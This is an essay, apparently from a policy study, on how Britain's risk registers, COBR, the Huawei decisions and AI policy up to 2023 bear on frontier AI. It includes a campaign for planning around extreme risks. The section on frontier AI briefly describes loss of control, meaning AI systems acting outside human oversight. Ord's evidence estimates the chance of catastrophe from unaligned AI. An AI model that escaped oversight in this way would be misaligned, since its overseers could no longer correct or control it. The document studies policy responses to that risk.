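# British national-security and risk-register traditions applied to AI

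## How Britain assesses and plans for national emergencies

The United Kingdom has a permanent system for dealing with national emergencies such as floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and power failures. Civil servants list the most serious emergencies the country could plausibly face in the next few years, score each for likelihood and impact, assign each to a government department, and plan for the consequences. The full list, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), is classified. A public version, the National Risk Register (NRR), first appeared in 2008, and the latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. When an emergency is too big for local services or a single department, the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, runs the central response through a crisis system called COBR. The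 intelligence agencies contribute at every stage.

Most of the hazards in this system are old, but artificial intelligence is new, and British officials have had to decide whether it is a risk in its own right or something that makes other risks worse. Those decisions depend on rules about what counts as an emergency and who is responsible for it.

### Law, departments and COBR

The legal basis for British emergency planning is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The *Amber Book* (2025), the UK central government's crisis manual, restates the Act's definition of an emergency as an event or situation that causes, or may cause, serious damage to human welfare, to the environment, or to the security of the UK as a result of war or terrorism. The words "may cause" mean that officials can treat something as an emergency before anyone is harmed. Only the security part of the definition requires a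 particular cause (war or terrorism), so a river flood and a hacked power grid both qualify if the damage to human welfare is serious enough.

Ministers do not get involved in most emergencies. The Act puts the main planning duties on Category 1 responders, which include the emergency services, local authorities and NHS bodies. Category 2 responders, such as utilities and transport companies, have the lighter duty of cooperating and sharing information. In England, 38 local resilience forums bring these bodies together to plan, and each forum writes a risk register for its own area. Priorities differ a good deal between areas. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists flood protection for low-lying land among its examples for Cambridgeshire, and cyber security for local services among those for Gloucestershire. Wales has four forums, and Scotland and Northern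 Ireland have their own equivalents.

The Act also lets ministers make emergency regulations in the most serious cases. It is under review, and the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on resilience policy, gives March 2027 as the date for the findings.

Above the local tier, every national risk has a lead government department, which must assess the risk, plan for it and run the response if it happens. The Cabinet Office assigns these roles. According to the UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, the lead usually goes to the department that already has the main policy responsibility. For example, the Treasury leads on disruption to critical financial services. The environment department leads the response to serious floods, and the department for local government then leads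 the recovery. When it is unclear which department should lead, such as when a fuel shortage turns into public disorder, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister's office on which to choose and, if necessary, leads the response itself until a department takes over.

COBR stands for Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, but the name also covers the meetings and the staff. The UK government uses COBR when an event has national consequences that spread from one sector to another, when the lead department can no longer coordinate the response, or when the event is unusual enough to fall outside existing planning assumptions. A ministerial COBR meeting is a Cabinet committee, so its decisions bind every minister. It has no fixed membership. The prime minister often chairs it, though a Cabinet Office minister or the lead department's secretary of state can do so instead, and the government's chief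 scientific adviser attends when ministers need scientific advice. In the year to July 2026, the Cabinet Office used COBR-supported structures for events including an attack on a Manchester synagogue, a run of winter storms, and the evacuation of more than 20 British nationals after a hantavirus outbreak connected with the ship MV Hondius.

COBR is for the acute phase of a crisis, when ministers need decisions within hours or days. Covid-19 lasted well beyond that phase, and in 2020 the government set up separate Cabinet committees for strategy and operations. The public inquiry into the pandemic later called for the Cabinet Office to lead in emergencies that hit the whole country at once. In an update on its response to the inquiry, the UK government (2025) accepted that such emergencies need stronger central leadership and made the Cabinet Office joint leader for each of them, but it kept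 the lead departments. It argued that departments have the expertise and know the people in their sectors, and that a second set of planners at the centre would leave everyone less clear about whom to call. In a national power cut, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore power, other departments would deal with hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate. Since July 2024, a single ministerial committee has overseen the longer-term work, and its name, the National Security Council (Resilience), suggests how closely British ministers link floods and power cuts to national security.

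### The intelligence agencies

Britain has three main intelligence agencies. MI5, the Security Service, works mainly inside the country against terrorism, espionage and other threats from foreign states. MI6, the Secret Intelligence Service, gathers intelligence abroad, largely from human sources. GCHQ intercepts and analyses communications and other signals. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that deals openly with the public and business. As the country's technical authority on cyber security, it publishes advice and helps the victims of serious attacks.

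The intelligence community contributes to the NSRA in several ways. The Cabinet Office told departments to consult it, where appropriate, when they write a scenario and again when they estimate the harm. These instructions appear in an internal guide to the method, apparently from 2019, which the Covid-19 Inquiry has since published (Cabinet Office, 2024). Intelligence matters most in judging how likely an attack is. According to the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019), officials estimated the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards mostly from models and records of past events, but relied on intelligence and expert judgement for malicious risks (those where a person or group intends the harm). They acknowledged that the method intelligence analysts use tends to push malicious risks towards the high-likelihood side of the chart, and that confidence in those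 estimates is usually lower because the threats change so fast.

### How a risk gets on the list

Until 2019 the government ran two separate assessments. The National Risk Assessment covered domestic emergencies over five years, and an earlier version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) covered wider security risks over 20. The Cabinet Office merged them so that officials could, for the first time, compare malicious risks directly with accidents and natural hazards, and risks at home with risks abroad.

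The NSRA deliberately excludes many scenarios. Under the entry tests in the Cabinet Office's guide, a scenario had to meet the Act's definition of an emergency or pose a serious threat to national security. It had to be credible within two years, which for most risks meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For an attack, officials could instead show that an attacker had the intent and capability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable to it. The harm had to be large enough to challenge central government. The scenario also had to represent a type of risk, because planners gain little from several versions of the same disaster.

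A department that wanted to add a risk had to make its case, with sources, to a cross-government steering group. The group asked whether the new scenario had consequences that no existing entry covered, and whether it was much more likely than the entries it resembled. Risks that failed went on a list for future review. A risk could fail because it was too improbable or too mild. It could also fail because nobody had enough evidence to assess it, which is a difficulty for any hazard with no history.

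Officials used to redo the whole assessment every two years. They now update individual risks as evidence comes in, and the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first public edition to draw on this rolling process. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the method, partly to allow several scenarios per risk, and plans to introduce changes from 2027.

### From scenario to score

Each risk owner starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely variations. The scenario is not a forecast, but the Cabinet Office asked for it to be "challenging yet plausible" and based on evidence such as intelligence reports, good data or historical precedent. A common standard helps make scores comparable across risks, because comparing them would be of little use if one department described a bad flood and another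 described the worst cyber attack it could imagine.

The department then estimates the chance that this scenario (not just any version of the risk) will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for non-malicious risks and two years for malicious ones, because, as the UK government explains in its 2026 guide, malicious threats can change much more quickly. The result falls into one of five bands:

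- 1: under 0.2%
- 2: 0.2% to 1%
- 3: 1% to 5%
- 4: 5% to 25%
- 5: over 25%

Each boundary is five times the one before. The top band starts at a low probability because everything in the assessment is fairly unlikely. In the 2025 register, the UK government compares this scale with the standard vocabulary that British intelligence analysts use for probability. The emergency planners' scale makes its finest distinctions at low probabilities, where the analysts' scale makes hardly any. The analysts' single phrase "remote chance", which covers 0 to 5%, spans bands 1, 2 and 3, while everything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" falls in band 5.

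Because the time windows differ, a cyber attack with the same likelihood score as a flood is more than twice as likely in any given year. If the risk is constant, a 25% chance of an attack over two years works out at about 13.4% a year, whereas a 25% chance of a flood over five years works out at roughly 5.6%.

For a malicious risk, officials assess whether anyone intends to carry out such an attack, whether they have the capability, and how vulnerable the target is. They combine these assessments into one percentage, which they place on the same five-band scale as the likelihood of a storm. The published method has no formula for combining them, so the result must depend a good deal on judgement. Because the method assumes an attacker, officials have to use the data and models they use for accidents when no one intends harm.

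Next comes impact, for which the owner works through seven dimensions:

- human welfare, which covers deaths, casualties and evacuation
- behavioural effects, such as public outrage or changes in what people do
- essential services, from transport and energy to schools and banks
- the economy
- the environment
- security, including the police, the armed forces and the courts
- international order, including Britain's relations with other countries

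Most dimensions contain several measurable indicators, and each indicator gets a score from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The government publishes only a sample of the thresholds. These are the ones in the UK government's 2025 register:

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
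| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

(The small overlaps in the casualty column are in the original.) The top band has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 1,001 people and one that kills a million both score 5 for deaths, and readers cannot tell them apart from the chart alone.

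Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the assessments, looking for weak evidence and inconsistent scores. An independent chair leads each panel. After the Covid-19 Inquiry called for more such challenge, the Cabinet Office set up a standing programme. By mid-2025, five expert groups were running and three more were planned. Officials also rate their confidence in each score, and the chart in the public register shows the uncertainty as a line through each dot.

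For the most sensitive risks, the National Risk Register (NRR) gives one averaged position for a whole group of scenarios, so a single dot for cyber attacks on infrastructure may cover some scenarios that are much worse than others. Some highly sensitive risks are not listed individually. A risk's absence from the NRR is therefore decent evidence about what the government is willing to plan for in public, but weaker evidence about what the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) contains.

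The risk scores inform planning indirectly. The government looks across all the scenarios for the consequences they share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity, and plans for the worst case of each rather than writing a separate plan for every risk. In an illustration from the 2019 assessment, the Cabinet Office imagined a terrorist attack with 400 casualties, an industrial accident with 200, a riot with 50 and a flood with 1,000. The planning assumption for mass casualties would then be 1,000, because a health service that could cope with the flood could also cope with the others. This approach gives the country some protection against disasters that nobody listed, as long as they do familiar kinds of damage.

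### A worked example: the pandemic

In the 2026 register, a pandemic has the highest impact score, 5, and a likelihood score of 4, meaning a 5% to 25% chance over five years. If the risk is constant, that is roughly 1% to 5.6% a year. The UK government based this scenario on an unknown pathogen ("disease X") and assumed that up to half the population would develop symptoms.

For the pandemic scenario in the 2025 edition, officials assumed that 50% of the population would fall ill. Of those who fell ill, 4% would need hospital care and 2.5% would die. In a population of about 67 million, that makes 33.5 million people ill, 1.34 million in hospital and about 840,000 dead. The emergency phase would last at least nine months. The scenario is "unmitigated", meaning the figures don't account for lockdowns, vaccines or people's own caution.

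The impact score is harder to reconstruct from public documents, but the Covid-19 Inquiry has published the pandemic page from a non-public edition of the NSRA, apparently that of 2022. The page, the Cabinet Office's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024), uses the same assumptions about illness and death and lists the points for each dimension. The pandemic scored 30 out of 35 for human welfare, 35 out of 45 for essential services, 13 out of 20 for security, 10 out of 25 for international order, 10 out of 10 for behavioural effects, 5 out of 5 for the economy and 0 out of 5 for the environment. The total was 103 out of 145, and the final score was 5.

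International order scored 5 despite receiving only 10 of 25 points, probably because one very bad indicator sets the score for its dimension, even if the others are mild. The final score works differently. The next entry in the same chapter, an outbreak of a new disease that Britain manages to contain, scored 5 on both the economy and essential services, but its final score was 4, with 48 points in total. So a risk needs to be severe across several dimensions to get the top final score.

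Editions of the register before 2023 used an influenza-like pandemic as their scenario, a choice that drew criticism after Covid-19. Current planning covers five routes of transmission, including air and insect bites.

### Acute and chronic risks

Everything so far applies to acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response, such as a fire, flood or attack. The UK government counts 95 of them in the 2026 register: 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Chronic risks are long-term challenges that erode the economy, national security or people's way of life. Climate change is the standard example, and the government also classes AI as a chronic risk.

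The NSRA once held both acute and chronic risks. In 2019 the Cabinet Office asked the owners of chronic risks to write their scenarios as an increase over a set period, so that a continuing harm like modern slavery could be scored alongside a gas explosion. The officials who ran the process admitted that chronic risks were an uneasy fit. Apart from a short explanatory passage in later editions, chronic risks last appeared in the public register in 2020. The UK government said in 2025 that it had left them out because estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, persistent problems. Its *Chronic risks analysis*, first published in July 2025, uses a separate method and now covers 26 such risks under seven themes.

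Each acute risk has a worst-case scenario, a score and a set of capabilities that responders will need, while the usual response to a chronic risk is a slower change of policy. The line between the two is partly a matter of choice. Antimicrobial resistance, the spread of infections that drugs no longer cure, had its own numbered entry in the 2019 NSRA and is now on the chronic list. Chronic risks also make acute ones worse, as when a pandemic arrives and antibiotics no longer work against secondary infections. Since 2025 the government has asked risk owners to show, at every update, how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to the emergencies they plan for.

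### Frontier AI and the question of cause

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the worry about these models concerns loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. Loss of control does not fit the categories above well. It could happen suddenly, like an accident, or build up over years. There is no record of past disasters from which to estimate its likelihood, and quite possibly no human attacker whose intent an intelligence agency could assess. When asked in a parliamentary question in February 2026 whether the next NRR would include loss-of-control scenarios, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

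A government can treat AI policy mainly as managing severe risks from the most capable models, and only secondarily as protecting consumers, workers and rights. This may be called the frontier framing. Britain adopted it early, with a strong emphasis on national security. A government could instead start with unfair hiring software, unsafe products, lost jobs or the misuse of personal data. The EU, for example, built its AI law on product safety and fundamental rights.

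Britain already scores pandemics and terrorist attacks on one chart, with help from its intelligence agencies. This might explain the difference, since a state with that habit might well see a powerful new technology as another threat to national security. But Britain has so far kept loss of control over AI off its published list of emergencies, which would be odd if the habit were that strong. It is unclear whether Britain's security tradition led it to focus on frontier AI, or whether the focus began elsewhere and the security institutions took it up later.

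## British technology policy before the frontier AI debate

If a security tradition explains Britain's early focus on frontier AI, it should also have shaped how Britain handled earlier technologies. The best-known case is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer whose equipment carried British phone and internet traffic while people with GCHQ backgrounds searched it for flaws. The intelligence agencies played a large part, but they became involved later than one would expect if their involvement were habitual.

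### Huawei and its evaluation centre

In 2003 BT, which runs much of the country's fixed network, told officials that Huawei wanted to supply part of a £10 billion upgrade. BT signed the contract in 2005. The Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, reported in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) that officials did not tell ministers until 2006. The Cabinet Office first said this was because the government had no power to block the deal. It later admitted that officials had known the government had this power, but had judged the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences of using it too serious.

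Nobody was clearly in charge. Trade and Cabinet Office officials chose not to block the contract, on technical advice from a part of GCHQ that answered to the foreign secretary. The home secretary was the first minister to hear about the security problem, but the legal power seemed to belong to the culture secretary. The trade secretary had talked to BT about the contract, but only about competition, and her officials did not raise security with her then. The committee blamed a "disconnect" between investment policy and security policy. This is evidence against the view that the British state instinctively treats technology as a security matter.

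MI5 told the committee in 2008 that the Chinese state could, in theory, exploit weaknesses in Huawei's equipment to get into BT's network. As other operators began buying from Huawei, the government suggested in 2010 that the company set up a centre to examine its products. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that November.

Huawei owned and fully funded the centre, but the staff were British and needed security clearance. The director, a former GCHQ deputy director, controlled the budget and hiring. GCHQ defended this arrangement by arguing that employees could see Huawei's internal database of defects and push its engineers to fix them, which outside contractors could rarely do. The committee thought it amounted to Huawei policing itself and wanted GCHQ to employ the staff. It also found that only three of the five operators with Huawei equipment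 used the centre, and that Huawei began releasing all the code the testers needed only in March 2012.

The National Security Adviser, the prime minister's senior official on security, then reviewed the centre in the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). The centre's staff stayed with Huawei, but in early 2014 the government added an Oversight Board. By the time of the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), the head of the NCSC chaired the Board, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms companies. The Board commissioned a yearly audit of the centre's independence and reported to the National Security Adviser. Ministers still decided Huawei's place in British networks, and the Board had no input into their 2020 decisions.

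In 2019 the centre's staff of about 40 completed 42 evaluations of single products and four larger studies of how operators had deployed them. The results got worse over time. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) still concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated the risks. Two years later the Board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. Skadden's *UK government issues report on Huawei* (2019) notes that the Board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. By 2020 the Board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risk. The centre therefore mainly found bad engineering, which matters for security because any attacker can exploit an accidental flaw.

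### From a cap to a ban

In July 2019 the UK government finished a review of telecoms supply chains but put off deciding what to do about particular vendors, citing recent American actions. The National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers chaired by the prime minister, made the decision on 28 January 2020. The government's *New plans to safeguard country's telecoms network* announced that "high risk vendors" would be excluded from the core of 5G networks and from sensitive places such as nuclear sites, and capped at 35% of the access network, the outer part that connects phones to masts.

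The NCSC (2020) made the technical case. Its criteria for a high risk vendor included the quality of the company's engineering, its share of British networks, its home state's influence over it, and whether that state could mount cyber attacks on Britain. Huawei easily met these criteria. The NCSC still preferred a cap to a ban, because a ban would leave operators dependent on too few suppliers, which is also a security risk. Its advice was not legally binding.

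The cap lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its products with tools British testers had never seen, and that the NCSC could no longer offer sufficient assurance about the new equipment. On 14 July the National Security Council banned purchases of Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). Johnston (2020) reported an extra cost of up to £2 billion in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*.

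Ministers presented the ban as a response to technical advice, with some justification, since the NCSC had warned in January that further sanctions could change its view. But the ban went further than the published advice. The NCSC told operators to stop buying 5G equipment affected by the sanctions, and it was still prepared to manage the risks of Huawei equipment already in use. Ministers chose to have all of it removed from 5G networks. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, attributed the reversal to pressure from Washington and from Conservative MPs, and the gap between the advice and the decision fits that account.

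The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave ministers the legal power to enforce the policy on Huawei. In October 2022 the digital secretary used it to send binding directions to 35 operators, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). She also pushed back two interim deadlines because some operators had warned that rushing could cut customers off. The communications regulator, Ofcom, collects information on progress, but ministers judge whether operators have complied, as Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) explains. Tarre (2026), in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, reported in January that replacing Huawei equipment was taking longer than expected.

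### Screening company takeovers

A foreign state can also obtain a technology by buying the company that makes it. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, lets ministers block such a deal or attach conditions. The UK government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021* lists 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, in which buyers must notify the government of an acquisition. They must do so before completing the deal, whatever its value, and Katten's *UK National Security and Investment Act* notes that the duty applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Officials then have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for further review. The business secretary originally made the final decision, but a Cabinet Office minister has done so since 2023.

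AI's place on that list is probably the best evidence that Britain saw AI as a security matter before the frontier debate. The evidence is a little weaker because the original regulations covered only companies developing AI for identifying or tracking people, objects and events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. They clearly covered a firm that made face-recognition cameras, but a firm building a general-purpose model might have needed legal advice to know whether it was covered.

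The definition also caught many companies of no security interest. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) confirmed that the government would drop "off-the-shelf" AI from mandatory screening. According to Clifford Chance's *Reforms to the UK's national security and investment screening regime* (2026), the new wording would require only companies that create or modify AI systems to notify, and most companies that only use someone else's would not have to.

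Ministers have used the Act sparingly. In the year to March 2026, the government received 1,324 notifications and cleared 95.6% of those it reviewed. It imposed conditions on eight deals and blocked one, which had a Chinese-backed buyer. Defence accounted for 47% of the acquisitions it called in. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, identifies three harms the government is trying to prevent: disruption of critical infrastructure or dependence on others for it, damage to British defence and intelligence capabilities, and the transfer of useful capabilities to an adversary. All three depend on who controls a technology, so a company under secure British ownership could build a very dangerous AI model without raising any of these concerns.

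### Data protection and online safety

British data protection law is based on individuals' rights over their personal data. Its main source is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018 and which Britain kept as domestic law after leaving the EU. Until Parliament loosened the rule in 2025, the law also tightly restricted decisions made by computers alone if they had serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. An independent regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, enforces the law. National security features in it mainly as a ground for exemption.

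The EU wrote most of this law, so it is weak evidence of what Britain would have done by itself. It is still some evidence, because Britain had its own Data Protection Act as early as 1984, and after Brexit ministers amended the European rules rather than proposing to scrap them.

The Online Safety Act 2023 is a better counterexample, because it is entirely British. It requires social media platforms and search engines to reduce the risk of illegal content and to protect children from harmful material. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act covers terrorist content and covert interference by foreign states, but Ofcom has devoted much of its attention to protecting children. Bird & Bird's *UK digital regulatory outlook for 2026* lists checking whether adult sites verify their users' ages effectively among Ofcom's plans for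 that year.

The Online Safety Act, which became law a week before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, is much closer to a consumer safety law than to a national-security measure. It regulates a powerful, largely foreign-owned industry that shapes what most of the population reads and watches, which Parliament could have treated as a national-security problem.

### AI policy from 2017 to 2020

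British AI policy in these years was mostly about growth and ethics. In 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti wrote a review for the government on expanding the AI industry, which included proposals on skills and access to data. Ministers made AI one of the "grand challenges" of their industrial strategy, and in April 2018 they announced a package of public and private support worth almost £1 billion.

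Parliament's main inquiry had a similar emphasis. In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of AI. This remit, quoted in the committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), did not include security. The committee wanted Britain to lead by putting ethics at the centre of AI, according to the UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018). It proposed a five-point framework, summarised in CMS's *AI in the UK*. Four of the points were that AI should serve the common good, be fair and intelligible, respect privacy, and come with education that lets people flourish alongside it. The fifth was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

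The committee was thinking at least partly of autonomous weapons, which it discussed along with cyber attacks, though that last principle could be read as an early worry about loss of control. Most of its report concerned data, jobs, schools and health care. It advised against a general AI law and thought existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. Its chair, Lord Clement-Jones, told the Lords that members had reached a high degree of unanimity (Hansard, 2018), so most of them probably shared this view.

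In 2017 the government announced its own institution for these questions, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and set it up the following year inside the digital department. The centre could advise ministers but had no power to make or enforce rules. Its first big reviews covered how online platforms target people with content, and bias in the algorithms that employers, lenders, police forces and councils use. Intelligence agencies had no obvious part in this work. In 2024 the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

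### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023 the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Much like the Lords committee, it mainly proposed regulating AI in each field where people use it, through the bodies that already supervise that field. The medicines regulator would deal with diagnostic software, for example, and the Financial Conduct Authority with a bank's lending model. The equality and data protection regulators would deal with a hiring tool that discriminated against women.

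Ministers gave all these bodies five principles to apply: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (people should be able to challenge a decision). They proposed no new regulator or law for the time being, though they expected to later require regulators by law to take the principles into account. A central team in government would monitor risks across the economy and look for gaps between regulators. Ministers briefly mentioned existential risk from very advanced AI as an unlikely but severe risk for that team to assess.

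The plan was appealing because a medicines regulator knows far more about medicine than a new AI agency would. Its weak point was coverage. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, argued later in 2023 that large parts of the economy, including much of recruitment, had no regulator with a clear remit or adequate powers. General-purpose models also fitted the plan poorly, because the same model can draft a legal letter, advise a patient and write malicious code, and so belongs to no single sector. Regulators who deal with a model only once it is in use may have little influence over the company that trained it.

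This suggests that the division of regulatory work could explain the focus on frontier AI, even without a habit of security thinking. Once existing regulators were responsible for everyday harms, the most capable models were the obvious remaining problem for central government.

### Where the security habit applied

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that was already among the world's leading AI laboratories, and British ministers did not intervene. They had few legal powers to do so, and there was little demand that they should. Huawei received more attention. The National Security Council decided its position on the company twice in one year, although Huawei owned no British network and operators could, at some expense, replace the equipment it sold them.

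Chinese involvement made the important difference in whether Britain treated a technology as a security matter. Its security institutions became closely involved when officials could name a hostile or untrusted state and a network, company or secret that it might exploit. They seldom reacted the same way to American ownership, or to harm from the ordinary use of a product, even on a very large scale. Britain therefore had a habit of treating foreign control, espionage and infrastructure as security matters, but the habit did not extend to technology in general. Its legal basis was also fairly new. In 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee could still find no proper procedure for weighing foreign involvement in infrastructure against security, and the two statutes that did most to create one both date from 2021.

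Some frontier AI risks fit this pattern well, such as a foreign agency stealing a model or using one to attack British networks, but loss of control fits it badly because it needs no attacker. A government guided only by this habit would have worried about who owned the best models and who might steal them, and could easily have missed the possibility that the models themselves might be dangerous.

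## The campaign to add extreme risks to British planning, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, a small group of researchers and former officials tried to get extreme risks into Britain's emergency planning. They were concerned with existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential, and thought advanced AI and engineered pandemics were the most likely causes. Most of them worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank whose two leaders had worked in government. Covid-19 gave them an opportunity by exposing serious faults in a planning system that British officials had considered a model for other countries.

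### Covid-19 and the influenza plan

The 2017 National Risk Register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for other emerging diseases, and officials gave both a likelihood score of 4 out of 5. According to the House of Lords select committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), up to half the population would fall ill in the influenza scenario, and between 20,000 and 750,000 people would die. In the scenario for emerging diseases, which included new coronaviruses, several thousand people would fall ill and up to 100 would die, whereas Covid-19 went on to kill more than 200,000 people in the UK.

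So officials had judged a new disease to be quite likely, but had underestimated the deaths by a factor of more than 2,000. British planners prepare for consequences that many risks share, so a country ready for 750,000 influenza deaths should have been able to cope with fewer deaths from another virus. The underestimate mattered more than it should have because the influenza plan was mostly about coping with illness, while Covid-19 required the government to stop people infecting each other. The pandemic strategy contained no plan for a lockdown, and Britain had too little capacity for testing.

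In 2016 ministers and officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the organisers concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe one. Exercise Alice, held the same year, simulated a large outbreak of the coronavirus MERS and raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that became urgent in 2020. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the classified NSRA, told the House of Lords committee there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would be influenza. Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, called the focus on influenza "monomaniacal".

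Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, similarly found in its first report in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario, planned more for a disease's effects than for preventing its spread, and paid too little attention to long-term risks and to how one emergency can set off another. She recommended a wider range of scenarios and an independent statutory body for preparedness. In reply, the government has broadened its pandemic scenario and brought in more outside experts, but it still bases each assessment on a reasonable worst case.

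Existential-risk researchers had made several of these criticisms in 2021, so Hallett's findings support their diagnosis of the risk system. The findings are not evidence about AI, and someone who had never heard of existential risk could have wanted the same reforms.

### Ord's three lines of defence

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, in 2020. In *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to the Lords committee the following winter, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about one in six, with more than half of that risk coming from AI. He estimated the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30, and from nuclear war at one in 1,000. He called these rough personal estimates and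 said other experts would differ.

"Three lines of defence" is a term from corporate risk management. In a bank, the staff who make loans manage the risk of default, a central risk office checks their work, and independent auditors check both. Ord wanted the same structure in government. The first line would be eight new units inside departments, each responsible for a type of extreme risk. One of these, an AI Risk Unit in the business department, would have three officials and cost about £260,000 a year. It would work on AI safety research, track AI progress and bring in technical experts. A unit in the Ministry of Defence would, among other tasks, try to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

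A new Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks would head the second line, with an office of 11 officials including the adviser. The adviser would take over the NSRA and hold departments to account for their plans. The third line would be an independent institute with 13 staff. Ord estimated the total cost at £8.26 million a year, about half of it to implement the first changes.

Ord's plan put a national security official in charge of the risk from unaligned AI, as well as pandemics and power grid failures, even though unaligned AI involves no foreign enemy. He evidently saw the security system as the part of government most likely to take such a risk seriously, or at least the part with enough authority to make other departments do so.

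Ord also said that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million and that about 20 experts had expressed interest in working in the new bodies. This made the plan cheaper and easier to start, but it also meant that people already convinced of the danger might help fund and staff the institutions that would assess it.

### Future Proof

In June 2021, Ord published a fuller version of the programme in *Future Proof* with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *Future Proof* kept the three lines of defence, but the Deputy National Security Adviser became a Government Chief Risk Officer, a title more familiar from business. The officer would assign each risk to a minister and check that the minister had a credible plan. *Future Proof* also criticised the NSRA for tending to leave out future and improbable risks, defining the reasonable worst case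 unclearly, and saying too little about how vulnerable the country was to each risk.

The contributors to the AI chapter were Jess Whittlestone of the Cambridge centre, Markus Anderljung of the Oxford institute, and Jade Leung, who worked on governance at OpenAI and sat on the think tank's board. They distinguished misuse of AI from accidents and from slower structural harm, such as a few companies or states gaining too much power. The report had five main requests on AI:

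- better forecasting and tracking of AI progress (£600,000 a year)
- a scheme to bring technical AI experts into Parliament and the civil service (£1.5 million a year)
- a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications
- stress-testing of computer and AI systems throughout their working lives (£200,000 a year)
- a new Ministry of Defence definition of lethal autonomous weapons, since the existing one was so demanding that no system in development could meet it

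The three costed requests total £2.3 million a year. In a separate chapter on research, Ord and colleagues asked for £35 million worth of free computing power a year for AI safety and other socially useful work.

A minister could have agreed to nearly all of these requests without believing that AI might destroy humanity, because hiring experts and testing military software are sensible even if AI never reaches human level. That probably made the requests easier to accept, but it also makes the campaign's influence harder to trace, since a government that later hired AI experts could have had many other reasons.

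### The sentence in the National AI Strategy

In July 2021 the Cabinet Office published *The National Resilience Strategy*, a call for evidence. In it Penny Mordaunt, the minister responsible, wrote that Britain needed to follow work on humanity's prospects against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters by organisations like the Oxford institute. The body of the document was more cautious. It described existential risks as statistically unlikely and suggested that it might not be practical for the government to plan for them. It left much of the monitoring to academic centres like those in Oxford and Cambridge.

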